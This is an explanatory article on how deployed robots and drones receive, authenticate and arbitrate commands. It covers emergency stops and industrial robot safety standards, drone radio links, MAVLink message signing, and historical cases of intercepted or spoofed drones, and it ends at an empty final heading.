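# Who controls robots: command, authentication and oversight channels in deployed fleets

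## How a robot receives and checks an instruction

A robot in a warehouse, hospital, street or home takes instructions from several sources. A person beside it can press a button, an operator in another city can steer it, a scheduling program can send it across a building, and its maker can change its software. A *command channel* is any path by which an instruction can reach a robot and change what it does, and a *commander* is any person, program or organisation whose instructions the robot accepts. Control of a fleet depends on which channels exist, what each robot checks before it obeys, and whether a person can still see and stop the robot when part of a channel fails.

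Robots gained these channels one at a time. Factories wired stop buttons to their early robots, and long-distance radio links came with drones. Fleet software, makers' cloud servers and AI models that plan a robot's actions came later. Nobody designed the channels as one system, but a robot on sale in 2026 can have all of them.

### The commanders of one delivery robot

Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels between a storeroom and a row of loading docks. Seven channels reach it.

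| Channel | Who or what is behind it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the body | Anyone within reach | Halts hazardous motion |
| Handheld controller | An operator nearby, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Speed and steering, moment by moment |
| Phone app | A customer or site worker, often through the maker's servers | Simple requests, such as opening the lid |
| *Fleet manager* | Software that assigns tasks and routes to many robots | Destination, route and sequence of jobs |
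| Maintenance access | The maker's technicians | Settings, maps and calibration |
| Software update | The maker's release system | Any behaviour, including the checks themselves |
| On-board planner | A program inside the robot, sometimes an AI model | The next movement |

The last three are easy to overlook as sources of commands. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), counts over-the-air updates among the features that older models of machine security do not fully capture. An update is arguably the most powerful command, because it can rewrite the program that decides which other commands to accept. The phone app also involves the manufacturer, which its user may not have in mind. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes how, when people operate a robot through a web browser, both the video and the commands pass through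 the manufacturer's infrastructure.

### The route of one order

To send a robot to dock 4, the fleet manager issues an order. One common format for such orders is VDA 5050, an open interface that the German car and machinery associations develop together. Its current text is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). The fleet manager writes the order as a list of points and the stretches between them, then sends it to a *message broker*, a server that passes messages between robots, apps and the maker's systems according to stored permissions. The broker delivers the order under an address that normally includes the robot's manufacturer and serial number.

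The fleet manager can release a route in stages. It marks some points as released, and the robot may drive only as far as the last of them. If nothing more arrives by then, the robot must stop there and wait. An order to "go to dock 4" therefore often permits the robot to drive only the next stretch, and the fleet manager extends that permission as the robot moves. Orders are sent on a best-effort basis, so one can be lost over weak Wi-Fi. The robot's next status report is the fleet manager's only confirmation that an order arrived.

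Under VDA's rules, a robot checks each order it receives and rejects any that has the wrong format, starts too far from the robot's position, includes a point the robot cannot reach, or requires a lift higher than its mast allows. A well-written forgery would pass all of these checks. VDA specifies no cybersecurity measures and leaves security to whoever configures the broker.

To rely on its orders, a robot needs five further checks somewhere along the route they travel. *Authentication* checks that a message comes from the sender it claims. *Authorisation* checks that this sender may give this instruction to this robot. A freshness check confirms that the order is new and not a recording. *Arbitration* decides which of several permitted commanders the robot obeys, and safety limits restrict the robot's motion, whoever ordered it. The checks can happen in different places, and passing one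 of them at one place proves little at the next. For example, the Wi-Fi password lets a laptop join the network but does not establish that the laptop may drive a robot. Sabouri notes that in four-legged robots, authentication at one layer of the communication system does not automatically extend to neighbouring layers.

### Who sent it, and when

The simplest way to prove who sent an order uses a *shared secret key*, a long random number that only the fleet manager and the robot have. The fleet manager computes a short tag, called a *message authentication code*, from the key and the words "go to dock 4", and sends it with the order. The robot repeats the calculation on the order it receives, using its own copy of the key. If somebody has changed the 4 to a 5 on the way, the tags differ and the robot drops the message.

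MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, which covers a message format widely used on drones, gives a concrete recipe. The key is 32 bytes long, and the tag is

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

where the plus sign means "followed by" and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into 256 random-looking bits. A 48-bit tag has about 281 trillion possible values, so a sender without the key has almost no chance of guessing the right one at the first try.

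Any device that can check a tag with a shared key can also make one. If the fleet manager, two tablets and forty robots all hold the same key, a correct tag on the dock order proves only that one of those forty-three devices sent it. A thief who extracts the key from one stolen robot can forge orders to the rest.

Public-key methods remove the shared secret. The fleet manager signs the order with a private key that never leaves it, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A *public-key certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority the robot already trusts, that this public key belongs to the name "fleet manager, north warehouse". Many systems combine public-key and shared-key methods. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a command system built for uncrewed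 military vehicles. The two ends exchange certificates once at the start of a session and derive a fresh pair of shared keys, one for each direction. After that, each message needs only a 128-bit tag for authentication.

An order can have a valid signature and still be old. In a *replay*, someone records a genuine message and sends it again so that the robot obeys it a second time. If someone replays the ten o'clock order at three, the tag and sender's name are still correct, but the robot could go to dock 4 while a lorry is reversing into the bay.

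The remedy for replayed messages is to have the authentication tag cover a value that changes with every message. A MAVLink receiver discards a signed message if its timestamp is older than the last one on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. Rebolo and colleagues allow only 400 milliseconds, which requires the sender and receiver to compare clocks first, and discard duplicates within that window. A receiver can also keep a register of the orders it has already carried out. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots that take missions from language models, the robot checks this register before any permission rule. All these checks depend on stored data, so a robot that restarts with an empty register, or with its clock set back, could accept an old order again. *AuthGuard-R* therefore calls for storage that survives a crash, a counter that only goes up,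 or a trusted record elsewhere. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute.

VDA's orders carry update numbers, and a robot rejects any number lower than the one it holds. The numbers are meant to sort out messages that a bad network has delayed or duplicated, not to protect against replay attacks. The robot compares the number only with its current order, and the number doesn't show who wrote the order.

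### Whether the sender may give it

Suppose a cleaning contractor runs its own robots in the same building, and its tablet holds a valid certificate. By mistake, the tablet sends "go to dock 4" to the parcel robot. The signature is correct, the sender is who it claims to be, and the message is seconds old. The robot should still refuse because the contractor has no right to command it, which the robot could not have learned from the certificate.

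Designers keep a program's proof of identity and its list of rights in separate documents. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) describes how this works in ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. A certificate ties a program's public key to a name, and a second signed file lists the message streams that name may read or write. A different authority may sign the second file. The current ROS 2 documentation describes the same design. According to Fazzari, the security features are off by default, and even after a builder enables them, the default mode still starts a program without protection if it cannot find the program's security files.

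The army system separates identity from permission more sharply. Encrypted military radios keep outsiders off the link, but they cannot stop a captured control station, which already has access, from issuing orders. That risk extends well beyond armies. Rebolo and colleagues therefore have one authority vouch for each station's identity, while the commander signs a separate credential that names the sender, the vehicle, the permitted operations, and the permission's start and end times. The commander can withdraw a single permission by broadcasting a revocation list, without expelling the station from the network.

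The separation also makes it quicker to hand a vehicle from one station to another. Over Wi-Fi, revoking the old station's permission and connecting a new one took an estimated 275 to 304 milliseconds. The handover took 49 to 87 milliseconds when both stations were already connected and the commander only rewrote their rights, leaving the first with permission to watch. Over a slow tactical radio, the advantage mostly disappeared, and both methods took between about one and two seconds. The ranges were computed from seven runs per test, with a tablet in place of a vehicle, and exclude the time a commander needs to press the buttons.

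Rights also need to specify which robot they apply to, because two robots may accept a command with the same name but differ in strength, load, sensors or access. "Go to dock 4" is riskier for a two-tonne forklift than for a parcel carrier. In *AuthGuard-R*, the sender's signature covers the identifier of one robot, so any other robot rejects the command, provided it has a trustworthy record of its own identity.

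*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for robots that ask one another for help, splits authority over a request into four questions: whether the asker may ask, whether the receiver may carry out the task, whether the request may displace what the receiver is already doing, and whether anyone must record it. Authority also does not pass down a chain of requests by default. If a parcel robot may ask a lift for a ride, and the lift may ask a door to open, that does not give the parcel robot the right to open doors.

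### From permission to movement

The dock order has now passed the authentication, freshness and authorisation checks. It may still conflict with another command, for example from a worker who has picked up the handheld controller, and arbitration decides which one the robot follows. Under VDA's rules, a robot that goes into manual mode drops its current order, and the fleet manager may not send another until the mode changes.

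The robot applies safety limits last, whoever sent the instruction. If the fleet manager has given the robot a corridor in which to steer around obstacles, the robot's motion software must constantly check that it is still inside and stop it if it is not. Speed limits and obstacle sensors provide similar protection at a lower level of the control system. VDA warns users not to treat its interface as a safety standard, which is sensible because a correct order from the right sender can still send the robot towards a person who has just stepped into the aisle. Surve and colleagues would apply the whole sequence of checks at every interface inside a robot, enforcing limits on who may communicate and what they may send, checking that each message is within safe bounds, and keeping a record for later audit.

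### Driving, helping and watching

The fleet manager chose a destination and left the driving to the robot. People who work with robots remotely may do much more or much less than that, and there are no settled terms for what they do. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering vocabulary for automated road vehicles, avoids the term "teleoperation" because its use in the literature is inconsistent.

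*Teleoperation*, in its narrow and most useful sense, is direct, continuous control of a robot's motion by a person at a distance. When the robot is a car, SAE International calls this remote driving. The remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and may overrule the automated system. *Remote assistance* is advice or approval from a distant person to a robot that keeps controlling its own motion. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

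A supervisor has less to do from minute to minute. They watch an autonomous robot that mostly needs nothing, and step in to stop it or send help. The European Union's Machinery Regulation includes a version of this role for autonomous mobile machines. According to a summary by the equipment maker HMS Networks, these machines must let a supervisor receive information from a distance and stop them safely. SAE International reserves "supervise" for the much more demanding job of a driver who is responsible for a partially automated car.

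The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. BSI (2023), the British standards body, groups monitoring, assistance and driving under remote operation. It counts immediate safety-critical interventions as remote driving rather than assistance, so a distant person who brakes for a pedestrian would seem to be driving at that moment, even if she touches nothing else. A practical test is to ask what happens if the connection drops mid-task. A teleoperated robot is left without a driver, while an assisted robot still has its onboard driving system and lacks only the operator's answer.

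A car that gets no answer needs somewhere safe to wait. The *minimal risk condition* is the stopped or parked state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the vehicle can stop in its lane or pull over to the shoulder. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, calls for the vehicle to bring itself to this state when it meets circumstances beyond its design, and treats those circumstances as triggers for requesting remote assistance.

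### What an operator needs

An operator in any of these roles has effective control only if she can see the robot's state, the robot carries out her commands in time, and she has a stop that works when everything else fails.

Operators depend on *telemetry*, the data a robot sends back on its position, state and surroundings, to see what it is doing. VDA tells fleet managers not to use the connection signal to judge a robot's health, and notes that a robot's reports may be incomplete or wrong while it is starting up. Telemetry needs authentication too, because an operator who acts on a forged position can cause harm even with a genuine command.

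How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on the machine. Sabouri puts the acceptable range for handheld control of a four-legged robot at 50 to 200 milliseconds, but warns that even 50 milliseconds can make such a robot miss a step on a staircase, which is a good reason to leave balance to the robot's own computer. The link alone can exceed that range. Rebolo and colleagues measured a round trip of about 5.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 839 to 968 milliseconds over the tactical radio. A robot moving at three metres a second covers 2.5 to 2.9 metres during the radio delay, before the operator's reaction time is added. Rebolo and colleagues recommend the radio for traffic between command posts and broadband links for driving.

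A stop button on the operator's screen sends its command over the same network as other messages, so the command may not arrive if the connection fails. VDA describes its procedure for cancelling an order as unreliable for this reason. One solution is a *heartbeat*, a signal sent at fixed intervals, whose absence makes the robot stop or fall back to a set behaviour. A robot that has stopped receiving its operator's signal is in a state called *lost link*, and it may keep moving. A robot that follows VDA's rules keeps its order when it loses its connection to the broker and drives on to the last released point, so it is unsafe to approach it on the assumption that lost contact means it has stopped.

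The *emergency stop* is a protected function that halts hazardous motion regardless of any other command. The button on the parcel robot's body deliberately skips authentication, authorisation and arbitration so that a bystander without a certificate can stop the robot if a foot is caught under its wheel. This also lets anybody halt the robot out of mischief, which on a flat warehouse floor causes a delay of a few minutes. On a staircase, cutting the power to a four-legged robot can itself be hazardous, because the robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance.

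## Factory robots and the wired stop, 1960s to today

The stop button is the oldest command channel on a robot. The arms that factories began to install in the 1960s had no network connection and could not check who was giving them orders, so anyone who could reach the control cabinet could command them. Engineers made this safe by controlling where people stood. Fences, keys and cables limited who could command a robot, as certificates and signatures do in newer robots. Factories still use most of this arrangement.

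### The fence and the gate

While a factory robot runs its program, a fence keeps people away from it. The fence's gate has an *interlock*, a switch connected to the robot's controls that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners can do the same job where a fence would be in the way. *Industrial robots*, published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), calls for these safeguards to be closed or working whenever the robot is in automatic mode.

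A gap in the fence around a robot can be fatal. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator, points to a 1984 alert about a maintenance worker who entered a robot's working range. The back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. OSHA's technical manual describes what appears to be the same accident and suggests that the guarding let a person in without stopping the robot.

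A robot that stops safely must also restart safely. In another of OSHA's cases, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the controller to resume, and the arm struck the worker. By the definition used here, that sensor was a command channel. In a third case, someone knocked a power switch and the arm hit the hand of a colleague who was servicing it. Under an earlier edition of the main robot safety standard, quoted in a manual for an ABB arm, restoring motor power should not be enough to start any operation. Maintenance workers can also lock the power supply off, which stops a colleague from switching it on by mistake.

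### The pendant and the enabling switch

Somebody still has to go inside the fence to program the robot. Swedish and Japanese studies cited by OSHA indicated that many accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people were within the arm's reach. The programmer carries a *teach pendant*, a handheld control that moves the arm and records its positions. In manual mode the arm must move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, which should give a person time to get out of the way.

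The pendant has a *three-position enabling switch*, which permits motion only while the programmer holds it in the middle position. The robot stops if she lets go or squeezes harder, and a frightened person may do either. With an ordinary two-position switch, a programmer who clenched her hand in alarm would keep the arm moving. For tests at full speed, DGUV also calls for a hold-to-run control, which the programmer must keep pressed for motion to continue, and a protected position with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot.

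The slow-speed limit is less reliable in some poses, called *singularities*, where the arm has an unlimited number of ways to reach its next position. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, from the North American automation trade association A3, warns that the joints can then swing faster than the limit while the tip of the tool stays still. The programmer's main protection then is the pendant she is holding.

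### One source of motion

The pendant protects the programmer only if nothing else can move the arm. Robot engineers call this requirement *single point of control*. OSHA defines it to mean that when one source has control, only that source can start the robot, and no other source can override it. If a production computer sends a start command while the programmer is inside the fence, the robot must ignore it.

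A key usually enforces the rule. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a selector that the user can lock in each position, with each position allowing exactly one mode. Makers may use access codes instead. A programmer who takes the key into the cell knows that nobody else is using it, but she can't be sure of that with a code.

This is a simple form of arbitration in which the person in danger has priority over everyone else. The rule limits who can start the robot but lets anyone stop it. NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, states in a guide to machinery requirements that the selected control mode has priority over all others except the emergency stop. The scheme does not identify the person holding the pendant, so it depends on the factory to control who gets through the gate.

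### What the stop button does

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives short definitions:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it.
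- **Category 2** brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. JVL, a maker of motor drives, reproduces that clause in one of its manuals. Category 1 can stop a fast, heavy arm in a more orderly way, but unlike category 0, it relies on the drives working for another moment.

A Category 2 stop is useful when a robot shares its space with people. When someone steps in, the robot pauses with its motors powered while a safety function checks that it stays still. OSHA notes that the robot can resume without anyone pressing a restart button once the system has established that nobody is in the space.

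According to NIST, an emergency stop command must hold until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. If several machines work together, the stop must also halt any equipment before or after the robot that would be dangerous to leave running.

The stop button is wired so that a broken circuit has the same effect as a press. In a typical design, a current flows through closed contacts in the button and keeps the *contactors* closed. These are the heavy-duty switches that supply power to the motors. Pressing the button interrupts the current and the contactors open. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a power failure also interrupts it. If pressing the button had to send a current instead, a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone needed the button.

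A single circuit can still fail dangerously, because contacts can weld shut or a crushed cable can let the current bypass the button. A *dual-channel* circuit therefore has two sets of contacts, two wiring paths and two contactors, and either channel can cut the power alone. A monitoring device compares the channels to detect a failure in one while the other still works. If only one channel opens, the device prevents a restart until someone has repaired the fault.

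A *performance level* is a claim about how reliable such a safety function is. ISO 13849-1 grades these levels from a to e by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for level d and below one in ten million for level e. Brandt, technology chief at the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, says in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that level e requires redundancy, a fault-tolerant design and certified components.

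These numbers are small for one robot but add up across a fleet. A thousand robots running all year accumulate 8.76 million hours, so a stop function that only just met level d could fail dangerously almost nine times. At level e, the figure would be below one. Such a failure harms someone only if it coincides with a need to stop. The performance level also doesn't measure whether the designer chose the right function, so a stop that meets level e can still act too late or stop the wrong machine.

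### Stopping by radio

A pendant's cable can trip the programmer, so makers also offer wireless pendants. A3's *News About Changes in Robot Standards* says an emergency stop device is not an emergency stop "when it isn't connected". Someone in an emergency may grab a pendant with a flat battery and press a stop button that does nothing.

A robot with a wired stop circuit stops as soon as the current does. A radio pendant can provide similar protection by sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the *timeout*, the robot stops. The robot cannot tell whether the battery has died, a steel rack has blocked the signal or the pendant has fallen into a tank, but it stops in every case.

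The timeout adds to the stopping distance. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second when its link fails. It has a timeout of 0.5 seconds, takes another 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

distance before braking = 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.9 m

distance while braking = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 m

The robot travels about 1.46 metres in all. If a stop message had reached it immediately, it would have travelled 0.71 metres, so the timeout roughly doubles the distance. Halving the speed shortens the distance travelled both during the timeout and after it, reducing the total to 0.59 metres.

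A shorter timeout also stops the robot sooner, but it causes more nuisance stops, in which a brief radio fault halts the robot. The table assumes that the pendant sends ten heartbeats a second, day and night, and that each has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Timeout | Lost heartbeats in a row that stop the robot | Distance travelled | Expected nuisance stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2 | 1.01 m | About 86 a day |
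| 0.3 s | 3 | 1.16 m | About 6 a week |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 1.46 m | About 1 in 32 years |

The last figure is too optimistic because real losses come in bursts. When a robot drives behind a metal shelf, for example, half a second of silence is quite likely. An engineer would have to measure the radio link on site before choosing a timeout. Nuisance stops are also a safety problem, since workers who lose production to them every hour have a reason to lengthen the timeout or bypass it.

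The heartbeat signal needs the same authentication and freshness checks as a command. Otherwise, a recording of it could keep a robot moving after the real pendant stops transmitting. Even a genuine heartbeat shows only that the link works, since the pendant could be lying on a bench. Including the enabling switch's position in the signal provides evidence that somebody is holding the pendant.

### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

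ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first major revision since 2011 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to OEM Magazine (2025). ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the part that covers the robot itself, includes single point of control among its safety functions, along with the enabling switch and speed monitoring. In a draft of the revision, ISO (2020) defined a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. By that definition, a software fault that breaks single point of control by letting a second computer start the arm is a safety failure, even if nobody is near the robot. The final text also incorporates requirements from separate standards for three-position switches and wireless controls.

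The revision added cybersecurity to the requirements for the robot's design and instruction handbook, but only as far as it affects the robot's safety. That would presumably include a change to a speed limit but not the theft of production data. The addition was overdue, since a fence cannot block commands sent over a network, and researchers had already attacked industrial arms that way.

OSHA suggests that employers check the safety settings themselves by comparing their *checksum*, a short number computed from the settings, with the one recorded at the last inspection. If the numbers differ, somebody has changed a setting. This works well for catching mistakes, but an intruder may be able to make the controller report the old number.

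ISO does not apply the new edition to robots built before its publication, so its requirements will spread only as factories replace their robot arms. The edition also excludes consumer, medical and military robots, service robots in public places, and the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a moving base. The law determines whether a maker has to meet any of the edition's requirements.

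### When stopping means falling

The emergency stop rests on the assumption that a robot without power is safe. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor with brakes in its joints, but a legged robot may fall over if its power is cut.

None of the three stop categories suits a legged robot well. Category 0 cuts power to the legs at once, so the robot could fall on the person who pressed the button. Category 2 keeps it standing but leaves the motors live, which IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow for an emergency stop. Category 1 is the most promising, because the robot could sit or kneel before its power is cut. But it would still be moving during that time, and it would need working joints and balance software, which may be what failed. The 2020 draft of ISO 10218 includes a note that some safe states exist only while the machine is under continuous control.

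This means more of the robot has to be reliable. An arm can run ordinary motion software as long as its stop circuit is good. In a legged robot, the balance software and the sensors it relies on help prevent injury, so they arguably need a performance level of their own. Brandt considers a fall by a robot of more than 30 kilograms a physical hazard, whether the cause is a power cut, a defect or a software error. His company sells arms that compete with humanoids, but the physics of such a fall is not in dispute.

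In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026), makers said they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, though some models were approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The German company Neura says its 80-kilogram robot will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself rather than topple. Dexmate avoids the problem of toppling by putting the battery and electronics in a low, wheeled base. Agility's humanoids were working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, a return to fencing robots off from people. In September, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Agility's newest model drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling shortens the robot's fall, but it protects the person only if the robot detects them in time.

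Makers have had to devise these measures without a common safety standard. BSI wrote in a proposal for one that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO approved the project, numbered 25785-1, in May 2025. By early 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, a report on a talk by A3's head of standards development. They had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so the project covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, whatever its shape.

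The project had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, and its organisers aim to publish in about May 2028. In *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, Jin (2026) reported in September on a different standard, which tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, as well as any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It therefore would not cover a humanoid that a person steers remotely at all times, even though that robot could fall over in the same way.

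## Drones and the radio link, 1990s to 2026

Like a walking robot, a flying drone falls if a stop button cuts its power, and the people underneath may not know it is there. It also has no fence around it, and until recently it had no cable to its operator. The crews of the first long-range drones had to steer, watch and stop their aircraft entirely by radio.

### The uplink, the downlink and the horizon

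The radio link of an unmanned aircraft consists of an *uplink*, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a *downlink*, which carries video and telemetry back. Either can fail alone. If the downlink fails, the operator may still be able to send commands but can't see their effect. If the uplink fails, she still receives video but can no longer send commands.

The simplest link runs directly between two antennas, which need a clear line between them. Over flat ground, the curve of the earth limits the range to roughly

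range in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √aircraft height), with both heights in metres

An operator with an antenna 2 metres above the ground can stay in contact with a drone flying at 100 metres out to about 47 kilometres. If the drone descends to 10 metres, the limit falls to about 19 kilometres. Hills, trees and weak transmitters shorten both distances. A drone therefore tends to lose its link as it descends, often just when the operator most needs to see.

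The American Predator, which flew over Bosnia in the mid-1990s, had a satellite link as well as a direct radio link, so it could fly beyond the horizon. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft and the picture takes as long to return. The operator therefore sees the result of moving the stick almost half a second late. Crews could tolerate this delay at cruising height but not on landing, so a team near the runway handled take-off and landing over the direct link, and a distant crew flew the aircraft in between. Newer networks such as SpaceX's Starlink have much less delay because their satellites orbit far lower, but they need thousands of satellites to cover the globe.

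### Losing the link

An aircraft that loses its operator's signal is said to be in lost link. It cannot simply stop where it is, so the operator chooses before take-off what it will do after a set time without contact.

| Behaviour | What it relies on | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, by hovering or circling | Battery or fuel, and usually a position fix | Obstructs other aircraft, then runs out of energy |
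| Return to a stored point | A position fix, the right stored point and a clear path | Hits a crane or hillside on the way |
| Land on the spot | Clear ground below | Comes down on a road, a crowd or water |
| Continue the mission | A plan that still suits the situation | Nobody can correct or cancel it |

Designers often combine these behaviours, so that a drone holds for a while in case the signal comes back, then climbs and returns, and lands if its battery runs low. Returning carries an extra risk in a war because the aircraft can lead the enemy to its operator.

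The behaviour chosen for a lost link is a command the operator gives in advance, and it can fail like any other. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back to base, but the Navy said a software fault prevented this. The helicopter flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

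Links can also be broken deliberately by *jamming*, which drowns a radio signal with a stronger one. Signal power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 1 kilometre from a drone delivers a hundred times as much power to it as an equally powerful operator's transmitter 10 kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapidly changing frequencies make jamming harder but don't rule it out. A jammer may also block satellite navigation, and then a drone with no other way to find its position can't return home either.

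### The Predator, the RQ-170 and a test in New Mexico

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had found video from a Predator drone on the laptop of a militant they captured in Iraq. Militants had recorded it with commercial software that cost about $26. This is the best established of the early cases because US officials confirmed the interception. They also said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft.

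The Predator's video downlink was unencrypted. Nobody had forged a command, but anyone who intercepted the video could work out when to hide. According to the newspaper, the military had known of the weakness since the Bosnian campaign and had assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. Encrypting the downlink took years because both the aircraft and the ground receivers had to be refitted.

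Two years later Iran showed a largely intact American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, on television. President Obama confirmed that Iran had the aircraft when he asked for it back, but how it came down is disputed. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the link so that the drone switched to autopilot. The engineer said they then sent it false navigation signals, a method called *spoofing*, so that it landed in Iran as though at its base in Afghanistan. US officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

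The engineer's story is coherent because it describes an attack on the lost-link behaviour, which requires no forged commands. But it remains unproven, since Iran has never published evidence that would settle the matter. Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, and a drone of this kind would probably also carry motion sensors that could expose a false position.

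A test in June 2012 made part of that claim more plausible. Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas flew a small civil helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, while government observers watched. From more than half a kilometre away, they sent the hovering drone false GPS signals that made it appear to be rising. The autopilot made it descend in response, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The team later published its method and results. The test is weak evidence about military aircraft, because civil GPS signals at the time carried no proof of origin.

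The drone's command link worked throughout the test. Its autopilot was following a genuine order to hold its height, but the false position made the drone descend. Authenticating commands is therefore not enough if the robot's measurements can be forged. A drone can compare GPS with its motion sensors, barometer and cameras, and reject a position that doesn't fit. Europe's Galileo satellites now also sign their civil navigation messages, although a signature alone does not stop someone from rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay.

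### A signed MAVLink message

Small civil drones rarely have military radios. Many use MAVLink, the open message format shared by ArduPilot and PX4, the two dominant open-source autopilots. Its first version had no authentication or encryption. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that anyone transmitting on the right frequency could insert commands. Version 2 added optional message signing.

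Suppose a ground station sends "return home" at midnight GMT as 2026 begins. It sets a flag that marks the message as signed, and a receiver whose software doesn't support signing must drop it. MAVLink's rules then have the ground station add 13 bytes to the end:

- **Link identifier, 1 byte.** This shows which of the drone's connections the message is using, such as Wi-Fi or a long-range radio.
- **Timestamp, 6 bytes.** This counts steps of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015, so here it would be 34,715,520,000,000. It must be higher than in the sender's previous message on the same link.
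- **Truncated hash, 6 bytes.** This is the 48-bit authentication tag, which only a holder of the shared key can compute.

The drone discards the message if the hash is wrong or the timestamp is too old. If the message passes and its timestamp is ahead of the drone's clock, the drone moves its clock forward to match.

The drone keeps a separate record of the latest timestamp on each link because the links have different delays. With a single record, a command sent by slow radio could arrive after a newer message sent by Wi-Fi, and the drone would reject the command as old. Under MAVLink, a receiver also must not update its clock from a message with an invalid signature. Otherwise, an outsider could push the clock ahead and make genuine commands look out of date.

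A receiver may still accept unsigned messages under rules its builder sets, for instance over a USB cable. It may also accept incorrectly signed ones, which could help an operator find a lost drone whose key is corrupted. Under MAVLink, the operator's screen should show a conspicuous warning in that case.

### What a signature leaves open

Signing does not protect against jamming, since a drone cannot check a message it never receives. It also does not encrypt messages, and PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that an eavesdropper can still read telemetry, commands and whole missions. A small drone that uses signing can therefore be open to eavesdropping, as the Predator was, unless its builder also encrypts the link.

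Theft of the key is more serious. PX4 stores the key on a removable memory card, where anyone holding the drone can read it. PX4 has no automatic way to change keys, so an operator who loses one drone over hostile ground has to change the key by hand on every other drone that shares it. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to one aircraft, but the operator then has more keys to manage.

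A restart can weaken the protection against replay. PX4 saves the current timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, which usually leaves a saved timestamp from the day someone set the key. Until the drone gets the time from a clock, a GPS fix or a new signed message, it could accept an old recorded message.

PX4 also accepts a few unsigned messages, including the heartbeat. This lets equipment that can't sign announce itself, but a stranger could imitate a ground station's heartbeat and delay a drone's response to losing contact with the real station. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, advises builders to treat a heartbeat as a sign that a device is present and never as permission to command.

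Many builders protect the radio connection instead of signing each message. PX4 treats signing as optional if an encrypted radio or a *virtual private network*, an encrypted tunnel across other networks, already authenticates the traffic. This is reasonable only if the protection extends all the way from the operator to the drone. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a drone controlled over a 5G mobile network. The network's encryption ended at the base station, so a compromised base station in the test setup could alter a command before passing it on. The operator saw a normal session while the drone carried out a different order. A signature made by the ground station and checked by the drone would have exposed the change.

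Signing messages doesn't help if an intruder controls the ground station, because the intruder's orders will carry valid signatures. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks whether each message fits an agreed sequence. For example, an order to stop the motors is harmless on the ground but should not follow an order to climb to 100 metres. The monitor limits the damage, though it can't detect a harmful mission made entirely of permitted steps.

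### The 2026 warning about unsigned commands

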